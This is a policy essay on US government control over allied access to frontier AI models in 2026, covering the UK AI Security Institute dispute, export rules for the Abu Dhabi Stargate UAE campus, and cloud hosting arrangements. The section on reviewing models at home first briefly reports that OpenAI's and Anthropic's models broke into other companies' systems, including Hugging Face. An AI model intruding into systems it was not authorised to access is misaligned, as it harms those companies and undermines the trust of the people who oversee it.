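On July 17, CNBC reported that the White House was taking over decisions about who could use the most powerful new models. Until then, Anthropic had picked its own Glasswing partners for Mythos, and OpenAI had run a similar cybersecurity consortium called Daybreak. Under a new program named Gold Eagle, the companies would need Washington's approval before bringing partners into a launch, according to CNBC's report (cited in Quartz, 2026; Constantin, 2026, *The White House is now deciding who gets access*).

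Quartz describes Gold Eagle as a clearinghouse. The June 2 order had also called for a clearinghouse, but one to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. If the two are the same body, it had gained a power over customers that the order did not give it.

The White House denied the substance of the report. An official said that the administration does not approve releases by private companies, that any dealings with the labs are voluntary, and that "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies."

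The denial is hard to believe as an account of what happened, though it may be legally accurate. The order disclaims any licensing power, and no statute requires a lab to ask permission before it adds a customer in Denmark. But officials had approved the Mythos list in June and seen the GPT-5.6 list the same week, and the Commerce Department kept the power to restrict either company's models again. Anthropic's later conduct also fits CNBC's account better. When it released Mythos 5.1 in September, it wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad, which it would not have needed to do if it had sole control over its customer list.

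### Project Glasswing and the queue of allies

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and released it only through vetted access because of the model's hacking ability. At first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it (Stanciuc, 2026, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*). Anthropic then said it would add 150 more organizations in over 15 countries. The June order interrupted that plan, and the first organizations to get Mythos 5 back were all American. After Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, Anthropic and the administration continued the wider expansion (Axios, *Trump puts allies on notice*).

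Access to one model did not carry over to the next. Mythos 5.1 went only to a set of American organizations, so foreign partners that had waited for Mythos 5 had to wait again. With a new version every few months, a short delay at each release can leave an ally behind for much of the year, even if Washington eventually approves every request. The delay may matter more than the eventual approval to a ministry that wants to find security flaws in its networks before an attacker with a similar model does.

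European institutions had openly demanded access since the spring. On July 1, the day after the controls ended, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the EU looked forward to "intensifying" its talks with Anthropic about joining Glasswing. In the meantime, the EU relied on OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, which gave it some defense but was from the generation before GPT-5.6.

The EU also had a delegation in the United States to arrange a technology dialogue that it expected to cover frontier models, chips and cybersecurity. Regnier set one limit, saying European legislation was "not up for negotiation." American officials had been attacking that legislation for more than a year. There is no public evidence that they offered Mythos in exchange for weaker rules, but someone probably connected the two subjects, since both had now come up between the EU and the United States.

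Europe's cooperation with Washington on supply chains did not seem to help it much in getting access to new models. In late June, while Washington was still restricting the models, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure the supply of minerals and other inputs to AI. A.J. Bhadelia, who handles government affairs for the Canadian AI company Cohere, told Axios that governments were deciding to work with the United States where they could and "build around what we can't." Cohere sells an alternative to American models, so this is partly a sales pitch, but the strategy is also reasonable for governments that signed a supply agreement and then had to wait for the models.

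The United Arab Emirates wanted a say in the rules. Omran Sharaf, its assistant foreign minister for advanced science and technology, said that trusted and strategic partners should be part of the process, so that countries apply similar standards "rather than having something that gets imposed." This was a larger request than the EU's, because Sharaf was asking for influence over who gets the next model, while a seat in Glasswing only lets a country use one.

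NATO leaders met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, a week after the controls ended. Drawing on Politico's pre-summit reporting, Stanciuc wrote that Trump would arrive with unusual leverage because Washington decided which members could use the most capable models. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued that AI was changing the threats NATO faced and that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. The official program was expected to barely mention access to the models.

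Popp's argument assumes that allies can get the models, which was in doubt. In July 2026, NATO membership did not entitle a country to the models Washington was using to defend itself, even though the treaty commits members to help defend each other. The alliance has 32 members, so an expansion to a little over 15 countries would leave many of them out even if it included only NATO members.

### Britain's testers lose access and regain it

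Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023, and leading labs have voluntarily let it test their models before release. Bloomberg calls it the world's best-funded government-backed AI body. The institute had tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before their launch in June, which came only days after the review order, so an American review did not have to exclude British testers.

In September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute, whose director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged the lack of access. On September 22, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Trump and the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, met at the United Nations the same day. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share their new models with the institute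 until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

A senior administration official gave Politico this reason: "Because they're American companies." The official said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That may be true if US agencies had finished with the June models before the British began. But if the policy was already in force, it is unclear why the White House needed to make a request, or why the request surprised the British.

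Anthropic appeared to comply, according to Politico. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI would comment, and there is no public account of whether OpenAI held back GPT-6. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) describes this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to the institute. It would be unfair to treat the two cases as purely the company's choice, given where the request came from.

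Washington had formally asked only to review models first, but that can leave no one else a chance to review them before release, because a company that has waited up to 30 days for American reviewers has a strong incentive to launch as soon as they finish. The institute could presumably test Opus 5.5 once it was on sale, like any other customer, but by then any dangerous flaw would already have reached the public. It could not do the same with Mythos 5.1, which was not on general sale.

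The White House soon reversed the ban. On October 11, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again give the institute early access to their models without defying the administration. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays the newspaper's account that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had privately lobbied for the change. The change covered Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. British officials had to lobby Washington even over DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London and makes its models partly there, because its owner is American.

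The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) noted that neither the White House nor the two companies immediately responded to Reuters about the report. The US seems to have withdrawn a request, which leaves the companies free to share their models but does not guarantee the institute access. It is also unclear whether US agencies still go first.

Still, the episode is evidence of allied influence. Britain got no exemption from the June order, despite a weekend of lobbying. But in the autumn it recovered its access 17 days after the request became public, without giving up its own plans for regulation. Burnham had just promised to use Britain's G20 presidency to pursue international safety standards, and Narayan was about to argue in a speech that labs could not be left to regulate themselves. The White House may have found it easier to concede early testing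 by one trusted institute than commercial access for a whole country.

### The case for reviewing at home first

The United States has a serious argument for going first. Stanciuc reports that during a government test, Mythos found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours. Officials who had seen that would want time to repair those systems before more people got the model. The White House gave essentially this reason in September, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Giving access to even a friendly foreign organization adds employees who might misuse a model and accounts that a hostile intelligence service might break into. Securing the government's network is also worth a delay of at most 30 days, if officials keep to that limit.

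This reasoning supports a delay for hundreds of companies better than it supports one for the institute, which was already testing American models and whose job is to find the same dangers. Much of the software in American hospitals and banks also runs in British ones, so both countries can fix a flaw that British testers find early. The two governments could test at the same time. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's former chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop an adversarial country from stealing their models. If he is right, withholding a model from the institute for a few weeks removes one of the smaller risks.

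Turning away an experienced tester also deprives Americans of a second opinion on new models. In July, OpenAI confirmed that its models had hacked into another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic later disclosed that its own models had broken into other companies' systems three times. Given these break-ins, refusing the tester's help looks like a poor way to protect American systems.

Washington may also have wanted a head start so that its spies could use software flaws before allies patched them. US agencies have tested Mythos for digital espionage as well as defense, and when an ally's defenders find and patch a flaw, American spies can no longer exploit it anywhere. No official has given this as a motive, and it may have played no part in the September request, but an intelligence agency that helps decide who gets a model will have an interest in keeping flaws it can exploit unpatched.

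### Secret lists and Rasser's alternative

A defense ministry deciding in autumn 2026 whether to build its network security around Mythos would need to know whether its country was eligible, how long approval took and what could get it removed. When Commerce first allowed some organizations to use Mythos 5 again, the administration did not explain how it would vet them or on what grounds, DW reported. By September, American companies were eager to become trusted partners but could not find out how membership worked, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*.

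American companies have representatives in Congress. Spencer Fane recounts that senators including Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff and Mark Warner sent the administration a letter on August 3, two days after the framework's deadline. A foreign ministry has to ask the White House directly, as Narayan did, or hope that an American company wants the same thing.

In a deliberately provocative hypothetical, the Center for American Progress points out that, with no public rules, the administration could secretly give one political party early access to new models before an election and deny it to the other. Similar favoritism among countries would be easier to get away with. An administration could move a government up the list for making a trade concession, or down for taxing American technology companies, and describe both decisions as security judgments.

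Some secrecy is justified, because publishing the exact test scores that worry officials would give attackers useful information about what each model can do. But officials could publish a list of eligible countries, a time limit for decisions and a way to appeal without revealing that information. Kerry, writing as the June controls were ending, also called for a more transparent and coherent policy.

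Rasser offers the most developed alternative. Under this plan, Congress would create a permanent agency to review the security risks of frontier models, with its own budget and new legal powers to act in an emergency. The same process would apply to every developer. Rasser wants remedies proportionate to the danger, since officials now have few options between doing nothing and shutting a model down. The plan also includes a path to mutual recognition, in which allied governments would accept each other's reviews so that a model need not pass a separate one in every country.

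The obvious objection is that companies or politicians would capture such an agency. Rasser replies that the existing system already allows this, since officials acted on Amazon's private claim about Fable 5. That is a convincing criticism of what happened in June, but it does not prove that a new agency would resist pressure from a determined president, so Rasser also asks for safeguards against capture.

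The benefit to allies would depend on what mutual recognition covered. If it had existed in September, Washington might have treated a British test as useful evidence and had less reason to repeat it. But the dispute was over who could see a model first, and an American agency could accept British results while still insisting on the first 30 days of access. Recognition would also do little to determine who may use a model after the tests. A treaty could settle both questions, though the Senate would have to approve it and a later president might withdraw.

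After a takeover, the agency would be reviewing models that its own government had ordered, perhaps for urgent military work, and it would come under pressure to approve them for American use and withhold them from everyone else. Allied testers would then be more valuable because they would not answer to the same president, but the lab's new managers would be less likely to welcome them.

### The order of preference a state-controlled lab might inherit

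If Washington took control of the labs, it would inherit their lists of partners along with their models. Nobody in the administration has published a ranking of allies, so this section is an inference from who got access to which models between April and October 2026, and the evidence is thin in places.

American security agencies would come first, followed by American companies that run critical infrastructure. Foreign employees of those companies might do better than most foreign governments, as they did on the June 26 list. Britain probably ranks first among the allies. Its testers were among the first foreigners to evaluate Mythos, and Washington restored their access within weeks. Close intelligence ties may help explain this, but so may the skill of the testers' institute, which gives the United States something in return for access.

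Individual organizations in the Glasswing countries would probably come next, chosen one at a time. EU institutions seem to rank lower, since they were still negotiating in July despite asking earlier and more publicly than almost anyone. The UAE is hard to place. Sharaf's request suggests it was outside the process, but it has money and data-center sites that the administration values. Organizations with close ties to China would rank near the bottom even in an allied country, judging by the reported concern over a South Korean telecommunications company.

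Anthropic, rather than Washington, may have determined part of this ranking. The company chose its first Glasswing partners, and Britain's institute built its relationships with the labs before the White House took an interest in them. A state-controlled lab might keep those relationships out of habit, or it might choose again based on Trump's preferences, which Axios describes as favoring partners that help the United States win the AI race. A country that offered electricity, chips or minerals could then move up the ranking quickly, although signing Pax Silica had not helped Europe much by July.

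A high place in this order would mostly determine how soon a country regained service after a general cutoff. It would not prevent the cutoff, as Britain found in June. Service might take longer to return after a takeover, because inaction by officials would prolong the cutoff. In October, the White House only had to drop its request for the companies to be free to resume sharing their models with the institute. If the government ran the labs, an official would have to approve each transfer to London and take responsibility for it before it could go ahead.

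## The Abu Dhabi data-center campus

The United Arab Emirates has tried to secure its access to American AI by hosting the hardware. In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the two countries announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data-center capacity, the largest planned outside the United States. An Emirati company is paying for the site, but the chips are American, American companies will run much of it, and the US Commerce Department decides who may import the chips. The campus is a good test of whether hosting the hardware protects a partner against a change of policy in Washington.

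### Owners, operators and users

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. At full capacity, it could use electricity equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand, according to Zanon's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026). The builder is G42, an Emirati AI company controlled by Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the president's brother.

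The first part of the campus is Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster named after the data-center venture that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank run in the United States. Khazna Data Centres, a G42 company, is developing it, as The National's *Stargate UAE progress* (2025) reports. G42 funds the site, according to The New Arab's *US UAE multi billion dollar AI data campus deal not finalised*, but is building the cluster for OpenAI and Oracle to operate. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. The machines are therefore on Emirati territory and probably owned by an Emirati company, but American companies decide what runs on them.

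The campus is mainly for users from outside the UAE. The official announcement reserves its computing power for the largest American cloud companies and other cloud providers that the two governments approve. About half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the site, close enough for fast service. American customers are expected to use the capacity and resell it, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi’s G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*. Stargate UAE accounts for a fifth of the planned campus. In September 2025, G42 was negotiating with Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and xAI over the rest, and Google was furthest along, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi-backed G42 aims to diversify chip suppliers for AI campus* (2025).

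In *Introducing Stargate UAE*, OpenAI promised to make ChatGPT available across the UAE and to support its use in government, energy, health care and education. But this is hosted access, which an American company can end even if the servers are in Abu Dhabi.

### Late, and within range of Iran

Very little of this was operating by late 2026. In December 2025, G42 expected to finish the first 200 megawatts in the third quarter of 2026 (Kamel, 2025, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*). On October 26, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* gave no date more precise than 2026. Epoch AI's page, updated on November 18, listed no capacity running and projected 200 megawatts for December and the full gigawatt for early 2028. Its newest satellite image was a year old, so the projection is based more on the pace of similar projects than on anything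 visible at the site.

The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* puts the capacity due in 2026 at 500 megawatts, a more optimistic figure that conflicts with the other accounts. It also says the ambassador confirmed in May that a first batch of advanced Nvidia chips had reached the UAE.

The war with Iran has also put the project at risk. After the United States and Israel began bombing Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf countries that host American forces. In March the attacks damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain, and Amazon's cloud service in the region was still disrupted in September. In April, Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which houses American troops and came under attack during the war.

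*UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters story published by The Straits Times, reports that the single campus will probably become a network of sites across the country. Officials were considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses, and might put the most sensitive facilities inside mountains. The first phase would go ahead at its existing site, with added protection. G42 said only that work was progressing as planned and that it was keeping the details under review.

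A takeover would make this danger worse. Amazon's data centers were damaged even though it is a private company with mostly civilian customers. A data center running models for a lab under US government control, especially one doing military work, would be a more obvious target and perhaps a lawful one. After a strike, the lab would still have copies of its weights elsewhere, but the UAE would have lost chips that take months to replace. Spreading the campus over several sites would reduce the damage from any one strike but would give the operators more places to guard against theft.

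### The fear of Chinese access

American officials have worried about China since before the announcement. In May 2025 the administration was considering letting the UAE import 500,000 of the most advanced chips a year, far more than the Biden administration's rules allowed. Fortune's *US mulls letting UAE buy over a million leading Nvidia chips* (2025) noted concern that some would end up in Chinese hands. A month later, the two sides still hadn't finalized the deal because of security questions. The first large license came only in November, when the U.S. Department of Commerce allowed G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s if it met security and reporting requirements (*Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*).

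By then G42 had already made major concessions. It removed equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei, after which Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in April 2024, took a board seat and gained the right to audit how G42 used its technology. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, a State Department under secretary, told Congress that G42 had agreed to build a monitoring system that would let American officials check who was using its clusters. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* describes these concessions and notes that each one won G42 a permission but not a lasting settlement.

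The safeguards work better against some kinds of leakage than others. Moving a rack of chips to China is hard to hide because the rack weighs more than a ton and needs liquid cooling. Renting time on the chips to a Chinese company through a subsidiary is easier to hide, and the monitoring system and customer checks are meant to catch this. Model weights are the easiest to move, since those of a trillion-parameter model take up roughly a terabyte and fit on a pocket-sized drive. A government that had just taken over a lab to protect its models would probably worry most about the weights, which counting chips does not protect.

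### The July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department gave the UAE much of what it had been asking for. Its rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the country out of two groups that Commerce associates with weapons proliferation and into a favored group that includes India, South Korea and European states. Commerce cited the UAE's help during Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) also linked the change to the UAE's growing role in American strategy toward Iran.

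The UAE did not get the same treatment as the rest of that group, however. Commerce has a worldwide license requirement for the most advanced chips but does not enforce it for most friendly countries. It still enforces it for the UAE, with exemptions for organizations on a list. The final recipient and every end user must be on the list, which has three parts:

- UAE government agencies, including the armed forces, but not state-owned corporations or government contractors.
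- G42 and its subsidiary Core42, for chips and servers only.
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, with their subsidiaries.

Anthropic is not on the list, but it or any other company may apply. The commerce secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser. Commerce offered less to MGX, an Abu Dhabi company that invests in AI, saying it intended to look favorably on license applications involving the company.

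Varghese's *UAE gets easier access to US AI chips* describes the change as one of the biggest upgrades to the two countries' technology partnership in years. That fairly describes its breadth, but the permission is easy to revoke. The 2018 export-control law allowed Commerce to issue the rule without advance notice or public comment, and Commerce could revoke it the same way.

Commerce might not even need to remove a company from the list to stop shipments to it. Egan, Leiter and colleagues (2026) point out in *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE* that a place on the list does not override the separate restrictions on end uses and end users in part 744 of the export regulations. Part 744 contains one of the two provisions that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used against Anthropic in June. Commerce could therefore block shipments to a listed company with another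 private letter, if it claimed an unacceptable risk that the chips would serve Chinese military intelligence. G42's history with Huawei would make that claim easier to defend than the June order was.

The exemptions for G42 and Core42 expire on April 6, 2027, unless Commerce gives notice otherwise. (Egan and colleagues give April 10, but the date in the rule is April 6.) If the two have not "become U.S. companies" by then, they must apply to stay on the list. The rule does not define a US company.

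### An American owner for G42

In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's account of the report, the options included creating a new company in the United States, but G42 had made no final decision and declined to comment on confidential discussions. Microsoft and the American private equity firm Silver Lake already own minority stakes in G42.

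TNW argues that ownership appeals to G42 because it is the only arrangement that never needs renewing, and "converts a licence into a property right." The US government's power over American companies weakens this argument. The government cut off two of Anthropic's models in a single evening, even though Anthropic was an American company. An American G42 would also still need Commerce to extend its exemption, which would otherwise expire automatically.

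A takeover of the labs makes the bargain look worse for the UAE. At present, Washington can block sales of more chips to G42 but has much less power over the chips G42 already owns. If American shareholders controlled G42, Washington could also gain power over the installed chips by giving those shareholders orders or acquiring their shares, and G42 would lose the main advantage of owning its hardware. G42 may still find the bargain worthwhile, because an operator that cannot buy chips for a half-built campus has little to protect.

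### How a takeover would reach the campus

Chip authorization would change least, because the government already controls it, but a takeover would change who argues for the UAE. OpenAI and Oracle now want chips in Abu Dhabi because they expect to make money there. Managers who answered to the government might prefer to send scarce chips to Texas, and they could cite the July rule, which promises the UAE access "without compromising U.S. digital infrastructure buildout."

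If the government controlled OpenAI, it could order the company to stop serving a customer in Abu Dhabi as easily as one in Ohio. If Oracle, the campus's other operator, stayed private, the government would need its cooperation or a legal order. Khazna's engineers could keep the power and cooling running without OpenAI or Oracle, but the machines would be of little use until someone with administrator access set them up again. There is no public account of whether G42 has that access.

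The lab's decision about where to put its weights would matter most. The July rule lets companies ship chips to the UAE, but it does not require any lab to put a particular model on them. A state-controlled OpenAI could keep its newest weights in the United States and install last year's model in Abu Dhabi. It could do this without revoking a license or breaking a rule, and Emirati users might find out only by comparing their results with those of American users. The lab would also have legitimate security reasons, since the campus is within range of Iranian missiles and Chinese espionage is a long-standing worry.

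A dispute over spare parts and software would harm the campus gradually. Replacement chips are subject to the same controls as new ones, as are some of the accompanying software and technical data. The drivers already installed would keep working, but without updates G42 would be left with known security flaws and might have trouble running the newest models.

### What 200 megawatts could still do

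The first phase gives a sense of how much the UAE would have left. Suppose that all 200 megawatts go to racks of Nvidia's GB300, the chip planned for Stargate UAE. One rack holds 72 of the processors and draws 132 to 140 kilowatts in operation, according to ServerSimply's *Inside Supermicro GB300 NVL72*. At the higher figure,

$$\frac{200{,}000\ \text{kW}}{140\ \text{kW per rack}} \times 72\ \text{chips per rack} \approx 103{,}000\ \text{chips}$$

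and at the lower figure about 109,000. The rack figures look reasonable. SemiAnalysis lists 1,400 watts per chip, or about 101 kilowatts for 72, which leaves the rest for ordinary processors and networking, and NVIDIA gives roughly 120 kilowatts for a rack of the previous generation. Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase, equivalent to 253,000 of Nvidia's older H100 chips, agrees with the count if one GB300 does the work of about two and a half H100s.

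The main uncertainty is whether the 200 megawatts include cooling. If cooling and other overhead took a fifth of the power, the chip count would drop to between 82,000 and 87,000. Either way, the project needed permission beyond the November 2025 license to finish the first phase. The 35,000 chips covered by that license would fill about a third of the phase, if Commerce was counting single processors.

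If the American models, updates, spare parts and operators' engineers disappeared overnight, but nobody could switch off the chips remotely and G42 gained control of the machines, it could load an open-weight model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, needs about 1,000 gigabytes of memory. A GB300 has 278 gigabytes available, so four chips could just hold the model, and eight would leave room for the extra memory that long requests need. At eight chips per copy, each rack could run nine copies and the whole site nearly 13,000. If each copy handled 100 requests at once, the site could handle about 1.3 million at a time, in a country of roughly 11 million people.

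That is plenty for the government, the hospitals and the banks. The model would be some months behind the best American ones, though, which would matter mostly for network defense.

The chips could also train a new model. If they ran at 40 percent of the speed Epoch AI gives for them, they could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, some 15 times the threshold at which President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report a training run. A lack of researchers and training methods would limit the UAE long before computing power did.

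The chips would wear out slowly. If 5 percent failed each year and G42 could not replace them, 77 percent would still work after five years. At 10 percent a year, 59 percent would. The remaining chips would by then be several generations old, which would probably be the bigger problem.

### Four outcomes

The UAE might notice very little change. A US government that took over OpenAI would inherit a contract under which someone else pays for the buildings and probably the chips, so it would have good reason to keep the contract. But a complaint about price or service would become a matter between governments, and Washington could ask for political favors in return. This is the most likely outcome in the near term, though Washington would probably hold back the newest models.

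A freeze on new chips would leave the UAE with what it had already installed. If that was 200 megawatts, the country would have a fifth of Stargate UAE and 4 percent of the planned campus. A freeze on G42 wouldn't require a decision, because its exemption lapses in April 2027 if nobody acts. But the eight American companies would keep their exemptions, so OpenAI or Oracle could buy the chips instead and put them in G42's buildings. The lapse would then shift ownership of the hardware from Emirati to American companies without stopping construction, an outcome Washington may prefer.

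Withdrawing models from hardware that is already running would do the most immediate damage, some of it to the United States. OpenAI would lose the capacity, and whoever owned the chips would be left with them idle. At SemiAnalysis's estimate of $2.31 per chip per hour for a big owner, that would cost about $2 billion a year for the first phase alone. If the owner was G42, it would have a strong reason to find another use for the chips. If it did, a hundred thousand advanced chips in the Gulf would be running models over which Washington had no say, an outcome it had spent years trying to prevent. That risk ought to deter a withdrawal, except in a crisis or after evidence that weights had leaked.

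If G42 owns the chips, the UAE would not need to seize them to take control of the campus. It would have to lock out the American operators and reset the machines. The July rule might make part of this legal. It covers transfers inside the country as well as exports, and it exempts UAE government agencies, so G42 could arguably hand its chips to a ministry without a license. Commerce could change the rule to prevent this, but it could not easily retrieve the chips.

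The UAE is unlikely to take over the machines while the American models are still running on them, mainly because of what it would lose elsewhere. It would get no more chips, might lose its investments in the United States, and would be in a dispute with the country whose forces help defend it against Iran. It might be more willing to take the machines once the models were gone.

### What the UAE can bargain with

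Money is the UAE's most obvious asset. It has pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. It has also promised to match every dollar it spends on the Abu Dhabi project with a dollar for American AI infrastructure, and Axios' *OpenAI, UAE to build massive AI center in Abu Dhabi* (2025) reported that the combined spending could total $20 billion. The labs still want more money. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, while Gulf funds were reportedly discussing joining a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round, according to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*.

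An investor has the most leverage before it hands over its money. MGX already has stakes in OpenAI and xAI, and a takeover could reduce their value. If the government took half of a lab's stock, a fund with 2 percent would be left with 1 percent. If it left the shares alone but directed the lab toward military work, commercial revenue might fall, and officials might object to a foreign state's fund seeing the accounts or product plans. MGX could sue for compensation, but it could not credibly threaten to take its money back. A Gulf fund that expected a takeover would do better to bargain for guaranteed computing capacity now than to rely on its influence as a shareholder later.

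Electricity and sites are harder for Washington to replace. American labs want more power than they can easily get at home, and the UAE can offer gas, nuclear and solar plants, as well as land to build on. The war has made that offer less attractive because a cheap site there may now need missile interceptors.

The UAE has limited alternatives to American chips and models. G42 has considered chips from AMD, Cerebras and Qualcomm, which would make it less dependent on Nvidia but no less dependent on Washington, because all three companies are American. The UAE has more choice in models. Abu Dhabi's own researchers have released open-weight models, including the Falcon series, and Chinese open-weight models are free to download. But the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for American technology, so heavy use of Chinese models would put its chip supply at risk while deliveries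 continued. After a US cutoff, it would no longer have that reason to avoid them.

Personal ties to Trump have probably helped the UAE, and they may not outlast his presidency. TNW reports that Sheikh Tahnoon approached the White House directly after the Iran war began. At the February hearing, Democrats pointed out that a firm with ties to the sheikh had bought 49 percent of the Trump family's cryptocurrency business, World Liberty Financial, months before the chip approvals. Helberg denied that the UAE had obtained technology it could not otherwise have had, and there has been no finding of improper conduct. A later administration could still reopen the approvals, and if it also controlled the labs, it could reconsider access to chips and models together.

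Saudi Arabia's state-backed company Humain received the same 35,000-chip license as G42 in November 2025, but the July rule did not extend to it. Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026) reports that Humain plans more than 6 gigawatts of capacity, is seeking an initial $2.5 billion from Saudi and foreign investors, and says the war has not delayed construction. Semafor describes Saudi Arabia as heavily reliant on American technology but on warmer terms with Chinese companies than the UAE is. Those ties give Washington a reason to keep Humain on individual licenses, which it can refuse one at a time. Saudi Arabia could also turn to Chinese companies if a takeover of the American labs went badly for the Gulf.

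## American models hosted in allied countries

The UAE tried to secure access to American AI by paying for a whole campus. Most foreign customers buy something smaller, such as a subscription, space in an American company's local data center, or a few racks of machines in a locked room at a defense ministry. What they would keep after a takeover depends mainly on who holds the model's weights and who can stop the machines. "Sovereign cloud" means cloud computing run inside a country under terms meant to keep data and operation under that country's control, but companies use the label for such different products that a customer can't tell from it who holds the weights or who can stop the machines.

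The table compares four common arrangements. The speed given for the first comes from experience in June 2026, and the other speeds are estimates.

| Arrangement | Who holds the weights | What a state owner could switch off | How fast | What would keep working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted access from US servers | The lab or its cloud company | The whole service | Hours | The customer's own data and software |
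| American cloud region in the customer's country | An American company, on local machines | The model, and perhaps the cloud beneath it | Hours to days | Buildings and power; other software if a local operator can run it alone |
| Disconnected copy on the customer's premises | The customer, though possibly in encrypted form | Updates, repairs and license renewals | Months, or at the next renewal | The installed model |
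| Downloaded open weights | The customer | Future releases | No immediate effect | The model, as long as the customer has chips |

### Servers in America and servers in Germany

Anthropic's shutdown in June showed how quickly hosted access from American servers can end, and a government that owned the lab could act just as fast. A customer could switch its software to another supplier's model, which might take days with preparation and months without it. But it would lose any version of the old model it had paid to adapt to its own work, because the adapted weights of a closed model normally stay with the supplier.

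Hosting a model in a cloud region, a group of data centers serving one area, moves the weights closer to the customer without handing them over. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) explains that Google, Microsoft and Amazon built such regions around the world partly because nearby servers respond faster and partly because some countries require data to stay within their borders. Neither reason has much to do with keeping access during a cutoff. If staff in Seattle administer the machines in Frankfurt, they can withdraw a model from Frankfurt about as easily as from Virginia.

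Germany has tried to improve on this by adding a German operator. In September 2025, OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a service for public-sector workers planned for 2026. Delos Cloud, an SAP subsidiary, was to run it in German data centers using Microsoft's cloud technology. SAP said it would expand Delos's capacity to 4,000 AI chips.

The service therefore depends on three companies, and a takeover might affect only one of them. If the US government controlled OpenAI but not Microsoft, Delos could lose the model and still have a working cloud. If the government also gave orders to Microsoft, Delos would have to keep the cloud software running without Microsoft's support. The announcement stressed data protection and German law, but after a takeover it would matter more whether Delos could run the model against OpenAI's wishes.

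The chips would be useful in either case. Under the assumptions used above for Abu Dhabi (eight chips for each copy of a trillion-parameter model and 100 simultaneous requests per copy), 4,000 chips could handle about 50,000 requests at once if they had similar memory. That is enough to serve about 1% of Germany's roughly five million public employees at the same time. A German operator that had already tested an open-weight model on the same machines could restore a basic service fairly quickly.

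### The International Criminal Court's email

The best-known European case of an American supplier cutting off a user involved email, and the two sides describe it differently. In February 2025, President Trump sanctioned Karim Khan, chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, over the court's arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. That May, the Associated Press, citing court staff, reported that Microsoft had canceled Khan's email address and that he had moved to Proton, a Swiss provider. European politicians took the report as proof that Washington could shut down an international institution through its software supplier.

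Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and that it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official" from Microsoft services. The accounts agree that Khan lost the service while the court kept it, but they differ on who made the decision. Microsoft's carefully worded statement allows for the possibility that the court disconnected Khan itself to protect everyone else's access.

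If that is what happened, the case is in some ways more worrying for allied customers than a shutdown would have been. An institution that depends on a supplier may remove its own official to keep the service, and Washington then does not need to order a general cutoff. A state-owned lab could ask a ministry to exclude a particular official, research group or contractor from a model, and the ministry might well comply. Keeping the servers in the Netherlands would not help, because sanctions apply to the supplier and the person. Later in 2025, the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government.

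### Disconnected copies for NATO and Britain

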